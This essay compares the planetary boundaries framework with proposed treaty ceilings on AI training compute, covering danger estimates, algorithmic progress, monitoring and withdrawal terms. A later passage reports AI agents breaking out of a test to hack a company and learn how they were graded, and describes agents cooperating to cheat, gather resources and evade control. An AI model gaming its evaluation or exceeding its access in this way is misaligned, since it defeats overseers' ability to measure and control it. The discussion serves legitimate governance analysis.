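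"Stealth" is too strong a word, because the researchers published their value judgements, but they also called the boundaries non-negotiable, which is hard to reconcile with that admission. Two people can agree that a certain level of carbon dioxide carries a 5% chance of melting an ice sheet and disagree about whether to accept that risk, without either making a scientific mistake. Scientists could avoid the problem by publishing the estimated risk at several levels and letting others choose among them.

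Åsa Persson, one of the 2009 authors, and Jonathan Pickering offer a reasonable defence of the framework. They argue that experts can propose boundaries in a continuing dialogue, while political negotiation sets "planetary targets" informed by those boundaries. The 2015 revision also stated that the framework does not dictate how societies should develop.

Governments have kept the decision for themselves. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*, the draft for the 2012 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro mentioned planetary boundaries by that April. The final text did not mention them. Biermann and Kim write that governments, especially those of poorer countries, would not accept placing the boundaries above the other Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and poverty. The critics are right about how the framework presents its limits, but experts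 have not gained the power that its language seems to give them.

### Limits that state the harm

In 2019 Rockström co-founded the Earth Commission, a group of natural and social scientists, partly to bring justice into the framework. Its main result, *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, gives two kinds of limit in the same units. Safe limits protect the stability of the planet, and just limits protect people from significant harm, such as loss of life, livelihood or home. The paper recommends that governments and companies use whichever is stricter.

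For climate, they used global warming since the late nineteenth century and graded both dangers:

| Warming | Likelihood of passing tipping points | People's exposure to significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0°C | Low | Moderate |
| 1.0–1.5°C | Moderate | High |
| 1.5–2.0°C | High | Very high |
| Above 2.0°C | Very high | Very high |

"Safe and just Earth system boundaries" sets the safe limit at 1.5°C and the just limit at 1.0°C. At 1.0°C, tens of millions of people live where, on at least one day in an average year, it is too hot and humid for sweating to cool the body. At 1.5°C, more than 200 million could face unprecedented average yearly temperatures, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea-level rise. These estimates use the 2010 population, so they leave out later growth. When the paper appeared, warming had reached 1.2°C, below the safe limit but above the just one.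 The researchers doubted that the world could return to 1.0°C in the foreseeable future, and called for adaptation and compensation in the meantime.

The just limit was stricter for air pollution too. The safe limit for haze over a region, based on the risk to monsoons, was an optical depth of 0.25 to 0.50. The just limit was 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, equivalent to an optical depth of about 0.17, and 85% of people breathe air that exceeds it. Adding a standard for safe drinking water lowered the limit on surplus nitrogen from farming only slightly, from 61 to 57 million tonnes a year.

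Their safe limit for climate, 1.5°C, is less cautious than the planetary boundaries rule would make it. On their own scale, the likelihood of passing tipping points rises from low to moderate at 1.0°C, so that is the safe end of the zone. They acknowledge that 1.0°C is consistent with the older boundary of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. An editorial in Nature (2023) called the 1°C limit perhaps the most striking change since 2009 and described it as stricter than 350 parts per million, but the two limits are about equally strict. The reasoning changed, because the older limit was meant to protect ice sheets and the 1°C limit is meant to protect a stated number of people from heat and flooding, which is open to question.

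The Earth Commission decided not to set a general cut-off for acceptable harm. The supplement to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* lists several standards in use. The pledge to leave no one behind would allow no additional deaths, and some agencies count 10 deaths or 100 displaced people as a disaster. Cancer researchers commonly work with risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The IPCC treats harm as severe when 10 to 100 million people are exposed. Ten million people were about one in 700 of the world's population in 2010. The Commission's climate limit comes closest to the IPCC's standard, the most permissive of the four.

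This openness largely answers the complaint that scientists hide their values in a number. Someone who thinks tens of millions is too many can use the same data to argue for a lower limit, and the authors accept that others may choose a different level of risk. Readers can also see more of their reasoning than they could of the 2009 group's, because *Nature* published their exchanges with the reviewers.

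Who should set the boundaries is still disputed. In Tandon (2023), *‘Safe and just’ climate boundary has already been breached, says contested study*, Biermann welcomed the attention to justice but said that definitions of justice belong in politics. The geographer Erle Ellis objected that a "self-selected group of scientists" had defined a safe space for humanity without consulting humanity, and was now defining a just one. About a third of the Earth Commission's members were based in developing countries, a clear improvement on 2009, but Biermann and Kim had already noted that it had no United Nations mandate and no formal link to the bodies that negotiate environmental treaties.

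Joyeeta Gupta, who co-founded the commission, replied that the numbers were a proposal for political debate. "We are not dictating anything to anybody," she told Tandon. The 2°C limit also began as a proposal. Germany's advisory council put it forward in the 1990s as one of its guard rails, and it became an international goal when governments adopted it in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Both it and the 1°C limit depend on a judgement about how much harm to accept, but governments negotiated the 2°C limit and can be held to it.

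## Training compute and estimates of where danger begins

Some AI researchers want governments to negotiate a similar limit on the amount of computing that anyone may use to train an AI model. The proposed control variable, training compute, is easier to check than many of the planetary ones. But estimates of where danger begins span a far wider range than any zone of uncertainty in the planetary framework, and the danger level itself falls from year to year.

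### What training compute is

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a huge amount of text, and a computer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications and additions. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. The speed of the chips, in FLOP per second, is then like the car's speed.

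Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. The largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same rate, sixteen H100s would need 1,000 years for that run, and 100,000 would need about two months. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

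Training compute doesn't include inference, the computing used to run a finished model. One answer takes very little, but a popular model's answers can add up to far more computing than its training did.

### Why some people want an international limit

The fullest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), comes from four MIRI researchers who want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until someone knows how to do it safely. A model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line, and nobody can reliably explain why a model made a particular choice. The researchers fear that a superintelligence with aims of its own would permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out, and they cite many experts who put the chance of extinction from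 AI at around 10%.

They want the limit to cover every country because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Ideally, a treaty would limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Anyone who has the weights can copy them, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Creating a dangerous model is therefore like tipping a lake with a folded response, in that cutting compute afterwards would not bring back the earlier state.

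### Training compute as a control variable

Rockström and colleagues wanted control variables that applied across a whole process, responded reliably when it changed, and had trustworthy data.

Training compute does well on the first test, because every model needs it and a multiplication is the same everywhere. Deciding what to count is harder. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later stages and the computing used to generate training data. The choice matters most for distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A treaty that ignored the larger model's compute would miss most of the compute that went into the smaller one.

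Each planetary variable also has a single value for the whole world, so one factory that emits too much carbon dioxide barely changes the global concentration. Training compute is measured separately for each model, and one run over the limit might be enough to cause the harm, so every developer has to comply.

On the second test, training compute is a fairly poor indicator. More of it generally produces a more capable model, but the exceptions are large. An Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed its makers because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding. And gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although both models used the same amount of training compute.

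Better data and better algorithms explain some of these gaps. Much of the rest comes from what happens after pre-training. Epoch AI found that abilities began to improve faster on three of the four measures it examined around the time that developers began to let models reason at length before answering and to use much more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. A ceiling on training compute would not limit gains from longer reasoning. These gains are also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

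Compute has its main advantage on the third test. Developers can estimate the total before they start, because they have to book the chips, and outsiders could in principle verify it by monitoring those chips. Nobody can do this for a model's abilities, and it is possible for few planetary variables. But the published data on compute are much worse than they could be. Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores because developers disclosed too little. These estimates cannot be used to test how well compute tracks ability, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

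### Published estimates of the danger level

The best-known attempt to estimate how much compute very powerful AI would need is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as dangerous AI. She used biology as a guide. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years of life. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Her other methods gave figures between these two.

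The top of Cotra's range is 10¹⁷ times the bottom, whereas the top of the carbon dioxide zone, which runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, is about 1.3 times the bottom. With a range as wide as Cotra's, the middle is uninformative, and the safe end depends almost entirely on which comparison someone considers the most pessimistic one worth taking seriously.

Developers have since trained many models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and Grok 4 took over a hundred times as much. None has transformed the world in Cotra's sense, which rules out the lowest values, at least for the software that their developers used. In the framework's terms, this evidence raises the safe end of the zone of uncertainty.

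Governments have also put compute thresholds into law, in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. These thresholds determine which developers have to report to regulators or test their models, and are not estimates of where catastrophe begins.

MIRI proposes a ceiling on training compute, but it writes that "nobody knows" how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research by itself. It describes its proposal as a gamble that the ceiling is low enough.

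### Why scaling laws do not settle the question

Developers do have a well-tested way of predicting what more compute will achieve. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute rises. In its simplest form, the relationship is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants measured in small experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11%. A developer can use this to forecast the error of a huge model before paying for it.

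The formula predicts how accurately a model will guess the next word, which is not a measure of danger. To estimate danger, researchers must work out what error rate corresponds to a harmful ability, such as designing a weapon. MIRI describes two methods they have tried. One estimates the error rate at which readers could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's. The other relates compute to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but those scores may not carry over to real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark scores.

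A model's error can also fall smoothly while its ability at a particular task jumps. GPT-3's early versions could hardly do arithmetic, and then scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people mark the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right improves steadily from 50% to 90%. If the test gives credit only for the whole answer, the model's chance of passing rises from 3% to 59%.

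Danger often depends on how often a model completes a whole task. A cyberattack with five steps fails if any step fails, so a model that improves smoothly at each step could go from harmless to useful for criminals within a fairly narrow range of compute. That would be a sharp response, like that of a lake. A single dangerous level of compute for all abilities is less likely, because success rates on different tasks would rise sharply at different levels.

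Scaling laws also hold only while the algorithms and the data stay the same, and developers keep improving both.

### How the danger level slides downward

If a better algorithm lets developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute, a danger level of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP becomes 10²⁷. People in the field call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. If D is the danger level now and g is the yearly improvement, the level after t years is

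D ÷ gᵗ

The most commonly quoted value of g is 3. It comes from a 2024 estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses along with others. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

Newer estimates are mostly higher. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability fell. The figure of 60 depends partly on how much weight the analyst chose to give each level. In August 2026, Barnett gave the whole range as 3 to 60.

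Suppose that danger would begin at 10²⁸ FLOP with today's software, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 times | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²² |

The danger level would drop below Grok 4's training compute within three years at the slowest of these rates and within one year at the fastest. If the largest training runs also kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and the danger level would shrink by a factor of 15 each year at the slowest rate and 50 at the middle one.

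Grok 4 came out in 2025, five years after Cotra's report. By the same arithmetic, developers using 2020 software would have needed between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³¹ FLOP to match it, depending on whether software improved by a factor of 3 or 10 each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a third and a half of the way up her range.

All these rates are uncertain. The estimates in Epoch's newsletter range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. They rely on few models, largely miss progress in the later stages of training, and count tuning a model to a benchmark as progress even when it doesn't make the model more useful.

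A ceiling on training compute might slow improvements in software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the modern design for language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the advantage grew with scale, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few good ideas that help more as developers use more compute. If so, a ceiling would also slow the fall in the amount of compute at which danger begins. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, however, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10²³. Epoch's newsletter notes that abilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that software can improve without larger training runs.

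Planetary thresholds also move, since a warmer climate lowers the safe limit for clearing land. But none falls by two-thirds in a year, and Rockström's group never had to revise a boundary just because time had passed.

### Whether today's models are already in the zone

Where the zone begins depends on which harm marks its far end. MIRI is thinking mainly of superintelligence. In explaining its 2025 proposal, it wrote that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in that sense, though they seemed close to some worrying abilities. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is broader. It includes any system that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. An AI that speeds up AI research counts even if it would never hurt anyone itself, so the zone starts much lower under his definition.

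The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered newer models and listed as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

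Three METR researchers reviewed the part of that report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing.

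In November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

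In February, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low", the phrase the planetary framework uses for the safe end of the zone. By November, METR and Anthropic agreed that it was "low". Two reports on different models are weak evidence, but the change is in the direction one would expect if the models had moved a little way into the zone.

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, reached the internet during a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) find this partly reassuring because the agents were bad at covering their tracks, people found out while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm", and known methods of control would have prevented the attack. But they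 admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they think AI may soon make large-scale hacking much easier.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a year after the book of that name. They describe the same summer as a series of groups of agents that cooperated to cheat, gather resources and gain access to the internet. They see this as a year's progress towards the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in the book.

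The two sides disagree more about how much warning small failures give than about what happened. If abilities and harm rise together, minor incidents will come before major ones and give companies time to react. If agents can hide what they do before they can do great damage, the warnings will stop when they are most needed. Nobody has a good way to tell which will happen. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to confidently bound the risk even for the coming months.

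The evidence best supports placing the strongest models just inside the zone of uncertainty if speeding up AI research counts as the danger, and probably still below it if only superintelligence does. Neither conclusion provides a figure in FLOP. Developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, and next year's software will reach the same abilities with less compute.

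## Setting a compute ceiling at the safe end

Two draft treaties would limit training compute in much the way that Rockström and colleagues limited carbon dioxide. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to create a dangerous AI, so both drafts would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ceiling chosen in the hope that it is low enough.

### Two drafts with the same ceiling

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the older draft. States would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold). Above 10²¹ FLOP (the Danger Threshold), developers would have to show that they followed safety rules such as outside audits. The Danger Threshold only triggers regulation, and Miotti did not estimate where danger begins. The draft describes both numbers as "imperfect proxies" for what a model can do, and governments would meet in Geneva at least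 once a year to review them as software improved. Miotti revised the text in 2025 but kept both numbers, although software is commonly said to improve threefold each year, which would have called for cutting them to about a ninth.

Miotti's ban covers possessing and using models as well as training them. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so under a literal reading of the ban everyone would have had to stop using it.

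The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI in November 2025 is more lenient on existing models, which people could keep using whatever their size. It would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the later stages that improve a model after its first long run, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each of these runs on site.

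A training run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the ceiling allows, the open model gpt-oss-120B five times, and Grok 4 about 500 times. By 2025 developers had trained roughly 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### MIRI's reasons for a low ceiling

MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Rockström's group reasoned the same way from the precautionary principle, treating ignorance as a reason for a low limit. But the driver knows there is a cliff, while the experts MIRI cites put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Stopping also delays the driver by only a few minutes, whereas MIRI's halt could last for decades.

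Uncertainty about where the danger begins would justify staying at the present level, but MIRI has two further reasons for setting the ceiling far below Grok 4. First, it wants new models to be less capable than existing ones, because AI companies have said they cannot rule out their models substantially helping a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and because the models may soon be able to do AI research. Second, MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better software would make a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable.

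The ceiling is much less cautious if software improves quickly. If software improves threefold a year, it would take more than five years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run to produce a model as good as Grok 4. At tenfold a year it would take under three years, and at sixtyfold, MIRI's highest estimate, about a year and a half. If the agreement came into force two years after Grok 4's release, the ceiling would be very strict at the slowest rate and would allow models better than Grok 4 at the fastest.

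Rockström's group derived 350 ppm from a range based on the history of ice sheets, but MIRI did not derive its compute ceiling from a range. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It with the same limits, calls its numbers guesses that need further study.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Some laws also set compute thresholds, but developers can legally cross them. In the European Union, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. A reader of MIRI's explanation warned that negotiators might dismiss a ban at 10²⁴ because regulators do not treat models of that size as a serious concern.

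Comparing a compute ban with a reporting threshold is misleading because setting them at the wrong level has different consequences. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers fill in unnecessary forms, but if a ban is too low, the world loses useful models. If a reporting threshold is too high, regulators miss a model they might still learn about in other ways, while a ban that is too high could allow a catastrophe. The right level for a ban could therefore be far above or far below the right level for reporting.

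Reporting thresholds also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the thresholds in law are fixed, while the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. More models cross the thresholds each year, and better software makes the models below them more capable. The paper adds that no government has an independent technical way to check the compute developers report.

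Other campaigners have proposed higher ceilings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a way to prevent human-level AI in Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numbers in these plans with MIRI's and with those in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others.

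| Rule or proposal | Level (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10²¹ | Safety rules apply |
| MIRI | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Miotti's treaty draft and MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties |
| *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence required |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Extra duties |
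| *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, and Miotti helped write plans at both ends of the range. The two plans with the highest ceilings also limit how fast a developer may compute. *A Narrow Path* caps the speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years. A speed limit gives governments time to react, which a ceiling on total compute does not.

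### A worked example

Cotra's range, the best-known published one, is a poor basis for a ceiling today. It is based on software from 2020, and developers have since passed its lower end without transforming the world. The following range is invented only to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose the danger level for today's software lies between 10²⁵ and 10³¹ FLOP, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that it lies at or below a ceiling C inside the range is

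log₁₀(C ÷ 10²⁵) ÷ 6

The safe end of the range is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle is 10²⁸, a thousand times higher. For carbon dioxide in 2009, the safe end was 350 ppm, only 22% below the middle of 450 ppm. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP carries a one-in-three risk, even though it is a tenth of the middle value.

The risk at a fixed ceiling also rises as software improves, because the whole range slides downward.

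| Ceiling (FLOP) | Risk today | After three years, software improving 3 times a year | After three years, software improving 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| 10²⁵ | 0% | 24% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 17% | 41% | 67% |
| 10²⁷ | 33% | 57% | 83% |

A ceiling at the safe end, 10²⁵, would be about a quarter of the way up the range after three years at the slower rate. MIRI's ceiling is ten times lower than the safe end in this example, and that margin lasts about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

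The example leaves out evidence from Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has not caused a catastrophe. If that rules out every danger level up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the risk at a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP falls from 33% to 7%, and the boundary should rise to Grok 4's level under the placing rule.

That conclusion is shaky, though. MIRI points out that tests of what models can do are unreliable, so a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has found or used. Developers may also add abilities to an old model later. And the evidence concerns 2025 software. If software improves tenfold a year, the evidence from Grok 4 about runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will apply two years later only to runs of up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

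### What carries over from the planetary boundaries

The most useful practice to copy is publishing the range of uncertainty beside the limit. Neither draft does this, so a negotiator who wants to raise MIRI's ceiling to 10²⁵ cannot see how much risk that would add. A published range would also show which disagreements matter, since two governments that disagreed only about the top of the range could still agree on its safe end.

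Both drafts have a second line on the safe side of the ceiling, whereas the planetary high-risk line is on the dangerous side of the boundary. Between MIRI's two lines, inspectors can check that developers use only software approved before the agreement. The gap also leaves room for software improvements that get past these checks. The lines are a factor of 100 apart, so if the danger level were just above the ceiling, software improving threefold a year would take about four years to lower it to the monitoring line, and software improving tenfold a year would take two.

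A compute ceiling, like a planetary boundary, needs regular revision, but it needs a different default for when nobody revises it. If the carbon dioxide boundary goes unrevised for five years, it is still roughly as cautious as before, whereas a compute ceiling left alone becomes more permissive. Under MIRI's plan, a technical body would update the numbers, and its head could change them in an emergency for up to thirty days. After that, the change would need unanimous approval from a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block a reduction. An earlier draft of the plan had a 15-member council that could decide by majority.

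Negotiators could avoid this problem by writing the reductions into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did with its schedules for phasing out chemicals. If the ceiling started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about 4 × 10²³ after three years. Governments would then have to agree to stop the reductions, rather than agree to make each one.

MIRI is fairly open about its value judgements. Scher and colleagues list the agreement's downsides, including useful AI left unbuilt, losses for industry and investors, the loss of the American lead in AI and some risk that governments abuse their new powers. They do not state how much risk of catastrophe remains at 10²⁴ FLOP, though the planetary framework does not quantify the risk at its boundaries either.

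A limit below the present level also has a precedent, since carbon dioxide was at 387 ppm when Rockström's group proposed 350. Such a limit is easier to meet for compute. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so governments could not return to 350 ppm quickly even if they all tried, whereas developers could stop large training runs on the day a treaty began. But the models they had already trained would remain in use, and people could run more copies of them.

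### Where the comparison fails

Rockström's group could point to the Holocene, when people lived for thousands of years with about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. There is no comparable period for training compute, because developers have used models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP for only a few years, and the software has changed each year. Carbon dioxide at 280 ppm traps as much heat now as it did in Roman times, but a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a much more capable model now than it did in 2023.

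People also disagree about where the zone begins. The same discussion of MIRI's post included a suggestion that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which one H100 chip could perform in little more than a day. *A Narrow Path* would allow licensed runs up to 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures are ten million times apart, while the zone for carbon dioxide begins at 350 ppm in every edition of the framework. If the zone began at 10²⁰ FLOP, placing the limit at its safe end would mean banning almost all machine learning, much as the zero boundary for novel entities forbids every untested chemical. The person who suggested 10²⁰ concluded instead that a plan should not depend on enforcing so low a limit.

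Moving from the middle of the illustrative range to its safe end removes 99.9% of the permitted compute, but it reduces a model's abilities by much less, because abilities grow far more slowly than compute. If research continued, software progress would make up for this thousandfold cut in about six years at threefold a year, or three years at tenfold.

MIRI's plan would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues argue that if only compute were limited, AI would still improve through better software, and home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They would check compliance with the research restrictions partly by interviewing researchers, of whom they think there are thousands or tens of thousands. A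 government that signed the agreement would give up both of the main ways of building better general-purpose models, more compute and better software, whereas a government that cuts carbon dioxide can keep its electricity by replacing coal with wind.

Whether a lower ceiling is worth its drawbacks depends mainly on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is. In the example, each tenfold cut within the range lowers the chance of reaching the danger level by 17 percentage points. For someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that any such level exists, the reduction is 1.7 points. If the catastrophe could be human extinction, even 1.7 points is a large reduction, and MIRI notes that the nuclear industry acts on far smaller risks. Someone who expects serious but recoverable harm could reasonably choose a higher ceiling.

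### The case against a low ceiling

MIRI concedes that a ceiling set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". It answers that people could keep using today's models, and that the new authority could approve larger runs for specific purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. This would preserve much of what AI already does but provide little of what a more capable general model might do.

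A low ceiling is also harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, which need about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling plants. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The table combines their findings with MIRI's estimate of an H100's speed.

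| Chips | Visible from outside? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | No | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

To break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer would need a facility that satellites can see, unless someone deliberately hid it. Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one container and four months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips have no known owner in public records. But the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

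The difficulty is greatest when the treaty starts. Only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines and memory they need, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Hidden sites would then have to rely mainly on chips made before the treaty. MIRI would require owners to move any group of more than sixteen H100s into a monitored facility, though it admits that inspectors probably could not reliably detect groups that small. MIRI deliberately gave ease of monitoring little weight.

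A low ceiling adds many small violations that nobody can rule out. This matters for trust, because Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A large secret run is no harder to find under a low ceiling, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs the same huge facility whether the ceiling is 10²⁴ or 10²⁷.

The incentive to cheat or leave may be the most serious problem. In the Magdeburg experiments, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, partly because withholding one chip barely changed the danger. Cheating on compute would look riskier to governments that believed a range like the one in the example, where training at twice a ceiling within the range adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would also hit the country that cheats. But a government that doubted the danger, or trusted its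 own engineers to handle it, would mainly see a chance to build a better model than its rivals.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such an agreement might end. He assumed that no country could switch off another's chips, so countries would comply mostly to protect their reputations, and a government that saw no acceptable way out would be more likely to cheat. None of the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties he reviewed set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. The 1922 Washington naval treaty, which limited the size of warships and their guns, is a worrying precedent because several countries broke its terms or its spirit before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

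Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest large data centre has taken to build. MIRI would require a year's notice, so that the other countries could make sure the one leaving was unable to build superintelligence. A longer notice period makes withdrawal less dangerous for the other countries but also makes it harder to join.

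*A short summary of AI 2040* summarises a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China pause temporarily and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It gives two reasons to doubt a permanent pause: it will almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and the longer it lasts, the more likely somebody is to build superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders can always shorten a halt designed to last for decades, and that five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. They admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

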